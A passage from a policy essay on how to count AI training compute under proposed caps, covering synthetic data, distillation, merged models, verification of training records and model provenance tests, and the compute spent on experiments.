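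Aguirre stops tracing compute when the trail reaches a person, whereas Dalrymple stops at a fixed date. Under Aguirre's rule, a novel written in 2025 adds no compute to the total for a model trained on it. Under Dalrymple's, the novel wouldn't be exempt, and the developer would have to account for any computation used to produce it. A date is easier to apply, because a dated archive can prove a file's age, while a finished text rarely shows how much of it a person wrote. An editor who rewrites half of a chatbot's draft has probably made a significant change and someone who corrects its spelling probably hasn't, but there are many cases in between.

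Erben and colleagues use a much narrower definition. They count a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights or if it creates inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state.

Their example for the second question is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP of search, while training on the move took only about 10¹¹. The search counts because the positions it produced were useful mainly to the version of the program that was playing. But a reusable set of AI-written exercises doesn't count, just as nobody counts the work of the people who wrote an ordinary dataset. Discarded branches don't count either.

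The European Commission's guidelines fall between Aguirre's definition and this one. They count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not public and the compute behind any weights the developer merged or reused, but not the compute used to train teacher models. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their exclusion of synthetic data conflicts with the preamble to the AI Act, which lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities to include.

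The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of notable models, and its guide to the figures, *Estimation*, has the simplest rule. A model's training compute includes its own pre-training and that of any base models used as components. Fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column. This suits a researcher who wants to compare models, but a regulator would have to combine the columns and decide how to treat teacher models. The figures are also rough, since even those with Epoch AI's highest confidence grade may be off by a factor of three in either direction, which is larger than the gap between the two ways of adding up the merged model's compute.

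### One student, four totals

Consider a teacher model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 8 × 10²³ FLOP. It writes 500 billion tokens of practice material, at a cost of 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or 10²³ FLOP altogether. An automatic filter keeps the best tenth. The developer then trains a new student model from scratch with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, using this material along with a large amount of human writing. In units of 10²³ FLOP, and without Dalrymple's weights, the ledger would read:

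| Rule | Teacher's training | Writing the material | Student's training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple; Aguirre | 8 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| European Commission, material kept private | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| European Commission, material made public | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Erben and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the student model is illegal by the wide definitions and uses less than half its allowance by the others. Any definition that counts the compute used to write the training material also counts the compute used to write the nine-tenths that the filter rejected. The European Commission counts it because the developer needed all the samples to find the best ones. Aguirre's definition also counts it, because a rejected sample might have passed the filter if it had turned out differently.

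A wide definition therefore needs a higher limit. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ is a thousand times the one in the draft treaties, and would allow both this student and a much larger teacher. Combining Aguirre's definition with the treaties' limit of 10²⁴ would create a far stricter rule than either source proposes.

### The links in dispute

Inherited weights are the least controversial link. All of these definitions include a base model's compute when a developer continues training from its weights. Partial inheritance is harder to handle. Suppose a developer takes only the layer that turns tokens into numbers, 1% of the parameters, from a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. Each pass through the old model during training helped shape that layer, so there is no natural way to separate out its share of the compute. Under Dalrymple's and Aguirre's definitions, the new model would inherit the full 10²⁵.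 Counting only 1% would be more lenient but arbitrary, because a small component can hold a large share of what is useful in a model.

Distillation from a teacher's internal outputs is a harder case. At each position in a text, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A student trained on these probabilities, called soft labels, gets much more information per token than one trained only on the teacher's output tokens. Erben and colleagues would count the operations the teacher uses to produce soft labels, but not the teacher's own training if its weights stay fixed.

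This can still be a large amount. Suppose the student in the example used its 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train 20 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens. If the teacher supplied soft labels for every token, it would perform 2 × 10¹¹ × 2.5 × 10¹² = 5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the student's own training. The student's total would rise to 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

Erben and colleagues' justification, that soft labels are tailored to the model in training and can't easily be reused, holds only some of the time. If the student writes an answer and the teacher assesses each token, the assessment depends on the student's current state. But a teacher can also calculate its probabilities for a fixed body of text, and the developer can store those probabilities and reuse them for other students. Under their second question, the operations used to calculate the stored probabilities should be left out, even though the student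 gets the same kind of help. A legal text would have to name soft labels explicitly or accept a dispute over each case.

When the student trains on the teacher's ordinary text, Erben and colleagues count none of the teacher's compute. Their reasons are practical: text is easy to store and reuse, auditors can't readily tell which model wrote it, and the number of rejected drafts behind each sample varies widely. They also point out that nobody knows how to calculate how much a teacher's training compute improves its student.

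Yet a model can learn a great deal from another model's text alone. Pistillo and Villalobos cite Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on explanations written by GPT-4 and ChatGPT, with about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. If a cap meant to limit capability includes soft labels but leaves out text, its coverage depends on the form of the help, and developers have a reason to prefer text.

Under Dalrymple's all-or-nothing definition, a student inherits a teacher's entire history even if it trained on only one paragraph from that teacher. Training data also often comes from many models. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI answers and ratings, drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that have not disclosed their compute. The ledger for a student trained on it would have to include all 17 models and their ancestors.

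Models that only judge others raise the same question. The research institute AllenAI used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate answers, then trained its open model Tülu 405B to prefer the better ones. Erben and colleagues calculate that this stage added about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP under their rule, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model. They exclude the compute used to train GPT-4o and to run it as a judge, since the ratings could help to train any model. Under the wide definitions, all of GPT-4o's training compute would count toward Tülu 405B's total.

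For merged models, Erben and colleagues follow the rule at the start of this section, counting the shared base once and adding whatever is unique to each version. Aguirre's definition has the same effect because it refers to a set of computations, in which each computation appears once. Dalrymple's wording is less clear, since "recursively aggregate transitive inputs" could mean counting the base once or once for each version. To avoid the 1.22 × 10²⁴ result, a drafter would have to write the word "distinct" into the rule.

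When a developer combines existing models into a mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues depart from their own principle and would count only the largest model. A mixture of ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each would therefore count as 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 10²⁶. They argue that the mixture mostly draws on abilities its parts already had. But if a developer joins separate models for text and images, they would count all the parts. They concede that the largest-part rule could conceal compute, but say there is no evidence yet that developers use it that way. The rule may be tolerable for a reporting threshold, but under a cap it would exempt nine-tenths of the ten-model mixture's compute from the limit. It seems safer to count every distinct part, as the European Commission does.

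When many models share a component, its compute shouldn't be divided among them, because the component doesn't become less useful to one model when another also uses it. If a developer uses the same image-reading module, trained with 10²² FLOP, in a hundred products, each product's ledger counts the full 10²² FLOP once. If two of those products are merged, the merged product's ledger still counts it once.

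### When the public web is full of AI text

A serious objection to counting a model as an ancestor whenever its text is used in training is that nearly every new model would then descend from nearly every popular chatbot. Developers train on the web, which now contains a great deal of AI output, much of it unlabelled.

The totals would soon stop distinguishing small models from large ones. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. If a new dataset included some text from each of them, and they had no ancestors in common, any model trained on it would start with a total of at least 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 200 times a cap of 10²⁴. A university's small language model and the largest commercial one would both be illegal, with almost the same total.

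Dalrymple's cut-off date of September 2021 is one answer. It falls more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so older text contains comparatively little AI writing. The date is simple to apply and would keep the small university model legal. But the exempt data gets older every year. A model trained only on it would lack information about later events, laws and programming tools, and anyone who added recent material would have to investigate where it came from. Moving the date forward would solve this but would also exempt all the AI text written in the meantime.

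The European Commission instead leaves out publicly accessible synthetic data, because it "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". That reasoning is sound for stray chatbot text in a copy of the web, but much less convincing for a dataset such as UltraFeedback, whose creators documented which models they used. Under the Commission's rule, publishing a teaching set removes the compute used to generate it from the student model's count, although the student learns just as much. A cap could keep the exemption for unlabelled text but count public datasets known to come from particular models.

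Another option is to count a teacher model's compute only if the teacher supplied more than a certain share of the student's training data. A stray paragraph from a teacher would then add nothing to the student's total, while a student trained mostly on one teacher's answers would inherit that teacher's compute. The existing proposals apply such shares to compute, not data. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, and Pistillo and Villalobos would ignore fine-tuning below 15%.

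Both of those limits apply to the combined amount, and a limit on teachers would have to as well. If 17 models each wrote an equal part of a dataset, each would supply about 6% of it, so a 15% minimum for each teacher would exclude all of them, even though models wrote the entire dataset. Even a combined limit depends on knowing roughly how much of the data is synthetic, and for web text developers can only guess. A workable rule would probably count the teachers a developer deliberately used and ignore synthetic text it picked up by accident.

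Aguirre argues in *Chapter 8* of the same essay that compute can be audited with relatively little ambiguity once good rules exist. That seems right for inherited weights, but most of the ambiguity about text is in the rules.

### When a total can only grow

A lineage's total training compute can only grow, because each new stage of training adds to it. A model that keeps receiving updates will therefore eventually reach any fixed cap.

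The merged model in the example has 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP on its ledger, which leaves 2.8 × 10²³. If its developer spends 2 × 10²² on an update every month, the fourteenth update uses up the allowance and the fifteenth is illegal, however small it is. That update might repair a security flaw or remove a dangerous ability. The developer could start again from scratch with an empty ledger, but it would have to repeat hundreds of sextillions of operations to get back to where it was. If the cap falls over time, as Miotti and Wasil expect theirs to, the developer would reach the limit sooner.

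The total also grows this way under the EU's rules, because the European Commission treats all later development by the same company, before and after release, as part of the same model. This does little harm there, since the 10²⁵ threshold isn't a cap.

A supporter of a strict cap could reply that it should stop a model from growing indefinitely. The earlier training is still present in the weights, and if small updates were exempt, a developer could use them to build a very large model. This is a fair objection to exempting each update separately, because six updates that each add 14% to all the training so far would more than double a model's compute without ever passing a 15% limit. If the limit applies to all updates together, as Pistillo and Villalobos propose, the developer eventually uses up the exemption and small updates are barred again.

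A regulator could instead restart the compute count at some point, and the EU has a partial precedent for this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then it has to document only its own changes. In the merger example, each specialised version adds 20% to the base model, so an outside company that made one would stay below that threshold. But the EU rule is for assigning responsibility for a model. It would work badly as a way to reset a cap, because the weights are just as capable after they change hands, and each company in a chain could add up to a third.

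An expiry rule would stop counting an ancestor's compute after a fixed number of years. This is easy to administer, but a model's total would drop abruptly without any change in its abilities. If compute expired after three years, the merged model's total would fall from 7.2 × 10²³ to 2.2 × 10²³ on the base model's third anniversary, and its developer would have room for a large new run.

Gradual discounts avoid the jump, but the stronger argument for them is that they can express all of a lineage's compute in today's terms. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate that MIRI cites, then 5 × 10²³ FLOP used three years ago achieved about what 5 × 10²³ ÷ 27 ≈ 1.9 × 10²² would achieve today. With old compute discounted at that rate, the merged model's total would be about 2.4 × 10²³ if only its base was three years old. A lineage could also continue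 indefinitely, because with a steady amount of new training each year, the discounted total settles at 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5 times that amount. Under a cap of 10²⁴, the developer could add about 6.7 × 10²³ every year.

That is a generous allowance, and over ten years the undiscounted total would reach 6.7 × 10²⁴. Discounts therefore make the most sense with a cap that falls as algorithms improve. Without discounts, compute used with older, less efficient methods would count in full against a limit designed for newer ones. However, the regulator would need an official figure for the rate of progress, and the threefold estimate is uncertain.

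Dalrymple's proposal would make room for maintenance more simply. Both thresholds would rise slightly every calendar day, and experts could vote to lower them after a discovery that made training more efficient. Dalrymple's purpose was to avoid a sudden leap in capabilities at the end of a pause, but in the merger example, an increase of 2 × 10²² FLOP a month would also be enough to keep the monthly updates legal. Every other developer would get the same increase, including those training new models from scratch.

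## Can anyone check a model's ancestry?

All the counting rules for a lineage depend on knowing which earlier models went into the latest one. A developer close to its cap has a reason to leave some out. Inspectors can check its account by examining training records or by testing the finished model for traces of its ancestors. Tests detect inherited weights very reliably but are much less reliable at detecting distillation. They also don't show how much compute an ancestor used, so inspectors have to get that figure from records.

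### Records kept during training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a record-keeping scheme for governments that distrust each other. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each AI chip pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy. The chip records a hash, a short code calculated from the weights that would come out completely different if even one weight changed.
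2. The developer keeps a training transcript for every model. It contains the training settings, the data in the order the model received it, and regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to the matching weights. To protect trade secrets, both sides check it by re-running parts of the training on an isolated cluster of chips that they both trust.

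The sample has to be large if the limit is low. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the draft treaties, and the world has ten million H100s. Shavit's formula implies that inspectors would need to examine about 760,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching, within a month, a run that reached twice the limit. Shavit assumes that one inspector can examine at least 1,000 chips a year, so this would take up to 760 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

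The scheme also deals with a developer that reports one long run as several short ones. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that a public formula generates from a short number, called a seed. Inspectors can repeat the calculation to confirm that the model started from scratch. A lineage cap allows developers to reuse weights, so it would also have to permit runs that start from a checkpoint already in the ledger. Any other starting weights would mean that an ancestor was missing from the ledger.

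Shavit left open the problem of proving that a transcript is genuine. The scheme borrows its basic method from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which proposed it as a way to prove who owns a model. The checker confirms that the initial weights look random and picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. It then trains from the earlier checkpoint in each pair on the recorded data and compares the result with the later one. Small hardware differences build up, so the two never match exactly and the checker has to allow some tolerance. Other researchers soon found ways to forge records that passed. The method was also meant to stop only forgers who would spend less than the original training cost, and a government hiding an illegal model might spend more.

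Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added two defences. One is to calculate the seed from the training data:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the items of data, ∘ joins codes end to end, and r is a random number that lets the developer train on the same data more than once. The seed fixes both the initial weights and the order of the data. If the developer later replaces one document in its declared dataset, the seed changes, and the data order it produces no longer matches the checkpoints. This makes it very hard to invent a false history that ends in the same weights.

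The other defence relies on memorisation. A language model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. For a text d and a checkpoint W:

memorisation = W's average error on unseen texts − W's error on d

If the transcript is true, this number should usually peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. Inspectors can calculate it for 1% of the data without retraining anything. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests use 1.3% of the original training compute. Inspectors would re-run only suspicious or randomly chosen segments.

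One of their experiments closely resembles the case of a model with a hidden ancestor. They joined the first half of one GPT-2 training run to the second half of another, so the final model's transcript omitted its actual early training. The weights jumped abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised the data listed before it. When the researchers smoothed over such a jump with artificial checkpoints, the memorisation test detected the fakes.

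These results come from small models. The GPT-2 run used 124 million parameters and 8.8 billion tokens, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is about 1/150,000 of a 10²⁴ cap. Choi and colleagues also checked published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters and found the same memorisation pattern. They describe their tests as a first proposal that can miss modest amounts of undeclared data in a few segments. The seed method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because nobody can list the model's practice answers in advance. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning can now take up a large share of training compute.

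Verification is still more a research programme than a working system. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research and development. They called a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order", although they think physical inspections could often substitute for missing technology. Transcripts also can't help with models trained before transcripts were required.

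### Comparing weights

When a model has no records, inspectors can examine its weights. Training normally starts from random weights, and two models that start from different random weights still differ in detail after training, even on the same data.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether two models are related. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small units, and their order is arbitrary because shuffling them doesn't change what the model does. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are unrelated, the matches are in random order. If one descends from the other, matched units are usually in the same position, because ordinary training doesn't move units around. The test gives a p-value, the probability that the positions would agree at least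 this closely if the models were unrelated.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related. The p-value was practically zero for all 69, and there were no false positives among the unrelated pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

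This version of the test fails if someone has shuffled the units. A more robust version compares how the units respond to text and works even on models with different designs, but its error rate has no mathematical guarantee. It still detected a model's parent after the researchers retrained any one of 32 layer components from scratch. It also identified which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1-8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, which would help trace models that inherit only part of a parent.

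The test has two limitations for a ledger. It requires both sets of weights, so it can't find an ancestor that a developer has never shown to anyone. It also can't distinguish a parent and child from two siblings. Inspectors would have to work out the direction of descent from other evidence, such as release dates.

Public repositories are a good place to use such tests. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face holds nearly three million repositories, and that more than 60% of its models have no parent listed. The paper's tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights and compares them with a library of 37 well-known base models. In a test on 15 models and eight possible parents, it identified all 13 true pairs and wrongly matched none of the other 107. The test was small, but many of the pairs were easy to confuse.

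The tool can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model. For one merger with a published recipe, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. This would help inspectors list a merged model's distinct ancestors. Other researchers have reconstructed family trees from the distances between models' weights, but Bin Adil and Aamir note that those methods fail on undocumented mergers and distillation.

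Weight comparisons have settled some public disputes. In 2024, the model Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Zhu and colleagues' test confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2-70B.

A dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was harder to settle. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a statistical profile of the model's weights and that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, and the group's analysis disappeared from the web. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that no neutral party could repeat the calculation. A treaty body with access to both models could at least have repeated it.

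### Comparing outputs

Many commercial developers keep their weights secret, so an inspector can examine only the model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation. The tester gives thousands of random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, then counts how often the suspect produces the same next token as each of the others. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control, the tester concludes that it is a descendant.

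They tested more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the models they identified as descendants really were, and they found 80% to 90% of the true descendants. More prompts exposed more descendants but also led to more false accusations, because the test began to pick up similarities that had other causes. The results depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four, selected at random, the share of correct accusations fell to 55% in one collection of models and below 10% in the other.

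These error rates are acceptable for deciding which models to investigate, but not for declaring a country in breach of a treaty. If inspectors accused 1,000 models at the rates for 3,000 prompts, 50 to 100 of the accusations would be false. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origins, but similar answers can mislead even without concealment. Zhu and colleagues found that, by one common measure, Llama 2's outputs were closer to those of the original Llama, which Meta had trained independently, than to those of CodeLlama, which was built from Llama 2.

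### Detecting distillation

A student model that starts from fresh random weights inherits none of its teacher's weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) confirmed this by comparing the weights of small language models. Its score perfectly separated 21 pairs of true relatives from 24 other pairs, and it classed the three distilled students as unrelated to their teachers. That result is correct for inherited weights, but under a cap that counts teachers as ancestors, the test would have missed three.

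Detecting distillation therefore requires other evidence, and researchers have made progress with several kinds. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that compares a suspected student with an earlier model from the same family to see which possible teacher's answers the newer model has moved toward. It identified the true teacher with near-perfect accuracy. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) reports 100% accuracy in a small test that used only text from the student and one suspected teacher, DeepSeek-R1. But to use these methods, an inspector must already know which teachers to suspect, and a treaty would also have to cover students that learned from many models at once.

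A teacher's owner can make detection easier by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that a student picks up during training. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested this on students with 24 different designs. In one of the harder settings, the method detected every student when the watermark was simple, but only about half when it was more complex. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) choose the teacher's words specifically to leave a detectable mark in the student, with little loss of quality. Neither approach can detect training on the unmarked AI text already on the web.

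In practice, accusations of distillation have relied on other kinds of evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of training on its Claude models, citing more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). Such records can show that someone collected a lot of text, but not which model trained on it or how much of it the developer used.

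A similar accusation became a diplomatic dispute that July. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported the official's claim that Moonshot, also a Chinese developer, had copied Anthropic's leading model. China rejected the claim, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reported that independent researchers pointed to a lack of evidence. Even if both companies had handed over their weights, comparing them couldn't have cleared Moonshot, because a distilled model would also have looked unrelated.

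### Which links could a treaty enforce?

Even a perfect test of ancestry would not supply the compute figures the ledger needs. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the p-value was practically zero both for Llemma, with its 750 billion extra tokens, and for Vicuna, which was adapted from Llama 2 with much less training. The strength of the match is therefore not a useful measure of how much training either model received. Inspectors can count a model's parameters from its weights, but to count its training tokens they need a transcript, which lists the data and every stage of training.

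Inherited weights are the link between models that a treaty could most realistically enforce. It could require every large new model to start from a verified seed or a checkpoint in the ledger, with a transcript of everything done to it since. The developer would then have to prove that its account was complete, so inspectors wouldn't need to find a secret ancestor. They would compare weights to check a developer's claim that it had started from scratch.

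Older open-weight models have no transcripts, so the parties would have to agree on a compute figure for each one. Some would be rough, as even Epoch AI's best estimates are. But if the official figure were fixed, every developer that built on the same model would start its count from the same number.

Teacher models are harder to check, and how hard depends largely on who owns them. If a developer distils its own model, the teacher has a transcript too, and inspectors with access to the company's logs could see that the teacher produced the training data. If the teacher belongs to another company, inspectors need that company's account records, and the company may be in a rival country. For text that a developer collected from the web, a transcript proves which documents the model was trained on but not who or what wrote them.

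The wide definitions of Dalrymple and Aguirre would therefore depend heavily on what developers say about their data. Under a strict cap, that would put honest developers at a disadvantage, because a developer that declared a teacher model could lose most of its allowance, while one that didn't disclose its teacher would probably lose nothing. A treaty could reasonably count inherited weights in full and count teachers only where logs or account records can confirm them.

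## Should experiments, failed runs and hyperparameter sweeps count?

Most of the compute that developers use goes into models they throw away, so a ledger of inherited weights leaves it out. This exploratory compute improves the final model without passing any weights on to it. For example, a team that tests fifty data mixes uses the results from all fifty to choose the best one.

### Where exploratory compute goes

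Before a large run, developers train a series of small models, measure how prediction error falls as compute rises, and extrapolate to choose the size of the final model. These scaling trials can use much less compute than the final run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) puts Meta's trials for Llama 3 at 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 0.2% of the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model.

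Developers also have to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate. In a sweep, they train the same model many times with different settings. In an ablation, they change or remove one component and retrain to see what it contributes.

Most sweeps and ablations use small models, and the results don't always hold for large ones, so developers repeat the promising experiments at larger sizes before the final run. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes small trials whose results didn't hold at larger scale and a training run that the team restarted after a trillion tokens. Hardware failures also waste compute, because engineers must repeat all the training since the last checkpoint. Some developers train a model to the end and never release it, perhaps because another version turned out better.

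### How much there is

The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's, for OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports, based on documents for investors, that OpenAI was spending $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the R&D total $5 billion.

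Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced from about spring 2024 to spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, it based its estimate on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the other models, it estimated the training FLOP, with ranges as wide as 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ for the video model Sora Turbo, and converted them to dollars. The final runs totaled roughly $500 million, or 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.

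The inputs are rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. The share falls to about 8% if OpenAI spread its research costs over three years, and rises to about 12% if it didn't spread them at all. Even with every GPT-4.5 figure at the top of its range, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. The other 90% includes basic research, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released, as well as failed experiments.

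Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these figures with the estimated cost of training the companies' published models. It estimates that final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, whose training may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out its video models lowers the share to 12.2%, which is too low because the total still includes research on video.

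Some open developers have measured their own projects. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the final runs for Olmo 3, AllenAI's family of 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, took 1.49 million H100-hours. Development took 6.85 million, or 82.2% of the total. The total excludes 4.9 million hours on a different kind of chip, used to generate synthetic data. Development's share was lowest in pre-training, at 68.5%, because the final pre-training runs were so large. It was above 91% at every post-training stage and reached 97.5% in mid-training, where the team tried many data mixes.

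*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), an earlier study of AllenAI's models that Morrison led, found that development took only about half the compute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of training stages. A model that is only pre-trained needs one main cycle of experiments, whereas Olmo 3 needed at least six.

The final training run of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model built by the research collaboration BigScience, caused about 37% of the carbon emissions from the project's computing, according to *BLOOM* (2022). The rest came from other work such as intermediate runs and evaluation.

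| Project or company | Basis of the figure | Final runs' share | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier OLMo models | Compute | about 50% | 2 |
| BLOOM | Emissions | 37% | 2.7 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | Spending | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Olmo 3 | Chip-hours | 17.8% | 5.6 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Spending | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 9.6% | 10.4 |

None of the last four figures measures FLOP, which a cap would limit. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because the chips sit idle between jobs and while engineers look for faults. This would make the gap smaller in FLOP, not larger as Morrison and colleagues write, since each hour of experiments contains fewer operations. If Olmo 3's experiments ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, their share would fall from 82% to 70% and the ratio in the last column from 5.6 to 3.3.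 The same assumption would lower OpenAI's ratio from 10.4 to 5.7.

Newer figures for the largest companies don't separate experiments from final runs. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training compute in 2025, without a breakdown. OpenAI's cloud spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and OpenAI's commitments for 2026 are around $50 billion. In September 2026 Epoch AI was still citing the 2024 breakdown, though the share spent on experiments may have changed a great deal since 2024.

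### Five runs, one model

Suppose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP applies to each model. A developer trains five full versions of a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP each, using a different data mix for each one, then releases the best and discards the other four. The five runs use 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, but under a rule that excludes discarded runs, only 9 × 10²³ FLOP counts, which is just under the cap.

Erben and colleagues would leave out the four discarded versions, which did not contribute to the released model's weights. Casper and colleagues would count all five runs. They argue that once developers benefit from a low count, they will find ways to move work outside it. Under their rule, this developer would cross the cap early in the second run. MIRI's draft agreement might have the same result, because it treats a large search for training settings as a single run.

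Which total describes the released model better depends on how much the five versions differ. The figures that Pistillo and Villalobos used for their 15% rule allow a rough calculation. Suppose first that the versions differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1% in prediction error. The best of five will then be about 1.16% better than average. By their scaling law, the equivalent increase in compute is:

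0.9884^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.08

So choosing the best of five is worth about 8% more compute. If the data mixes matter more and the standard deviation is 5%, it is worth about 49% more, as if the developer had trained one version with 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The exclusion rule understates that figure by a third, while the full count of 4.5 × 10²⁴ is more than three times as large. A single run with 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would reduce the error by 21%, but its full count would be the same as that of the five smaller runs.

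This calculation probably understates the value of the search. It uses average error on general text, but the developer may be choosing for a particular skill, such as programming, where the versions could differ much more. It also leaves out what the developer learned. The developer can train the next model on the winning data mix from the start, and under an exclusion rule the compute used to find that mix never counts toward any model's total.

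A developer can also reuse versions it has discarded. If it averaged the weights of all five, Erben and colleagues' rule for merged models would count 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it used the four weaker versions to write training text for a sixth model, their rule would count none of the compute behind the text. An inspector therefore has to know what became of every discarded checkpoint, and a developer can't prove that it has deleted every copy. It is also impossible to know which run is the final one until the developer has compared them all, and by then it is too late to stop any of them.

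### Rules in between

A fixed multiplier is the simplest compromise. The regulator multiplies the compute of the final run by, say, five, so that 9 × 10²³ counts as 4.5 × 10²⁴. Nobody has to keep records of experiments. But if the factor is the same for everyone, it has the same effect as lowering the cap. A cap of 10²⁴ with a factor of five allows final runs of up to 2 × 10²³, however many experiments the developer ran.

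No single multiplier would fit, either. The ratios in the table range from 2 to about 10, and they vary even within one project. If the whole development effort for Olmo 3 counted toward its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the total would be 6.6 times the chip time of that model's own training. For the 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model, it would be 28 times. Morrison and colleagues recommend that each developer report its own measured multiplier, but to check that multiplier for a cap, an inspector would need the same records as for counting the experiments directly.

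A second compromise is a separate research allowance. Barnett discusses caps on the total operations an actor may use in a given period, for example 10²¹ FLOP per month, with the budget resetting each month or after an audit. A regulator could combine such an allowance with a cap on finished models. Developers could run experiments that fail within the allowance, and nobody would have to decide which experiment belonged to which model.

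A research allowance large enough for ordinary development would also be large enough to train a complete model. If utilisation was 20%, developing Olmo 3 used about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take about 400 years at 10²¹ FLOP per month. Fitting it into one year would require about 4 × 10²³ FLOP per month, enough to train a model at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap every two and a half months. The allowance would therefore need a limit on the size of any single research run, and a rule that moves a run's compute to the model's ledger if the developer uses the weights.

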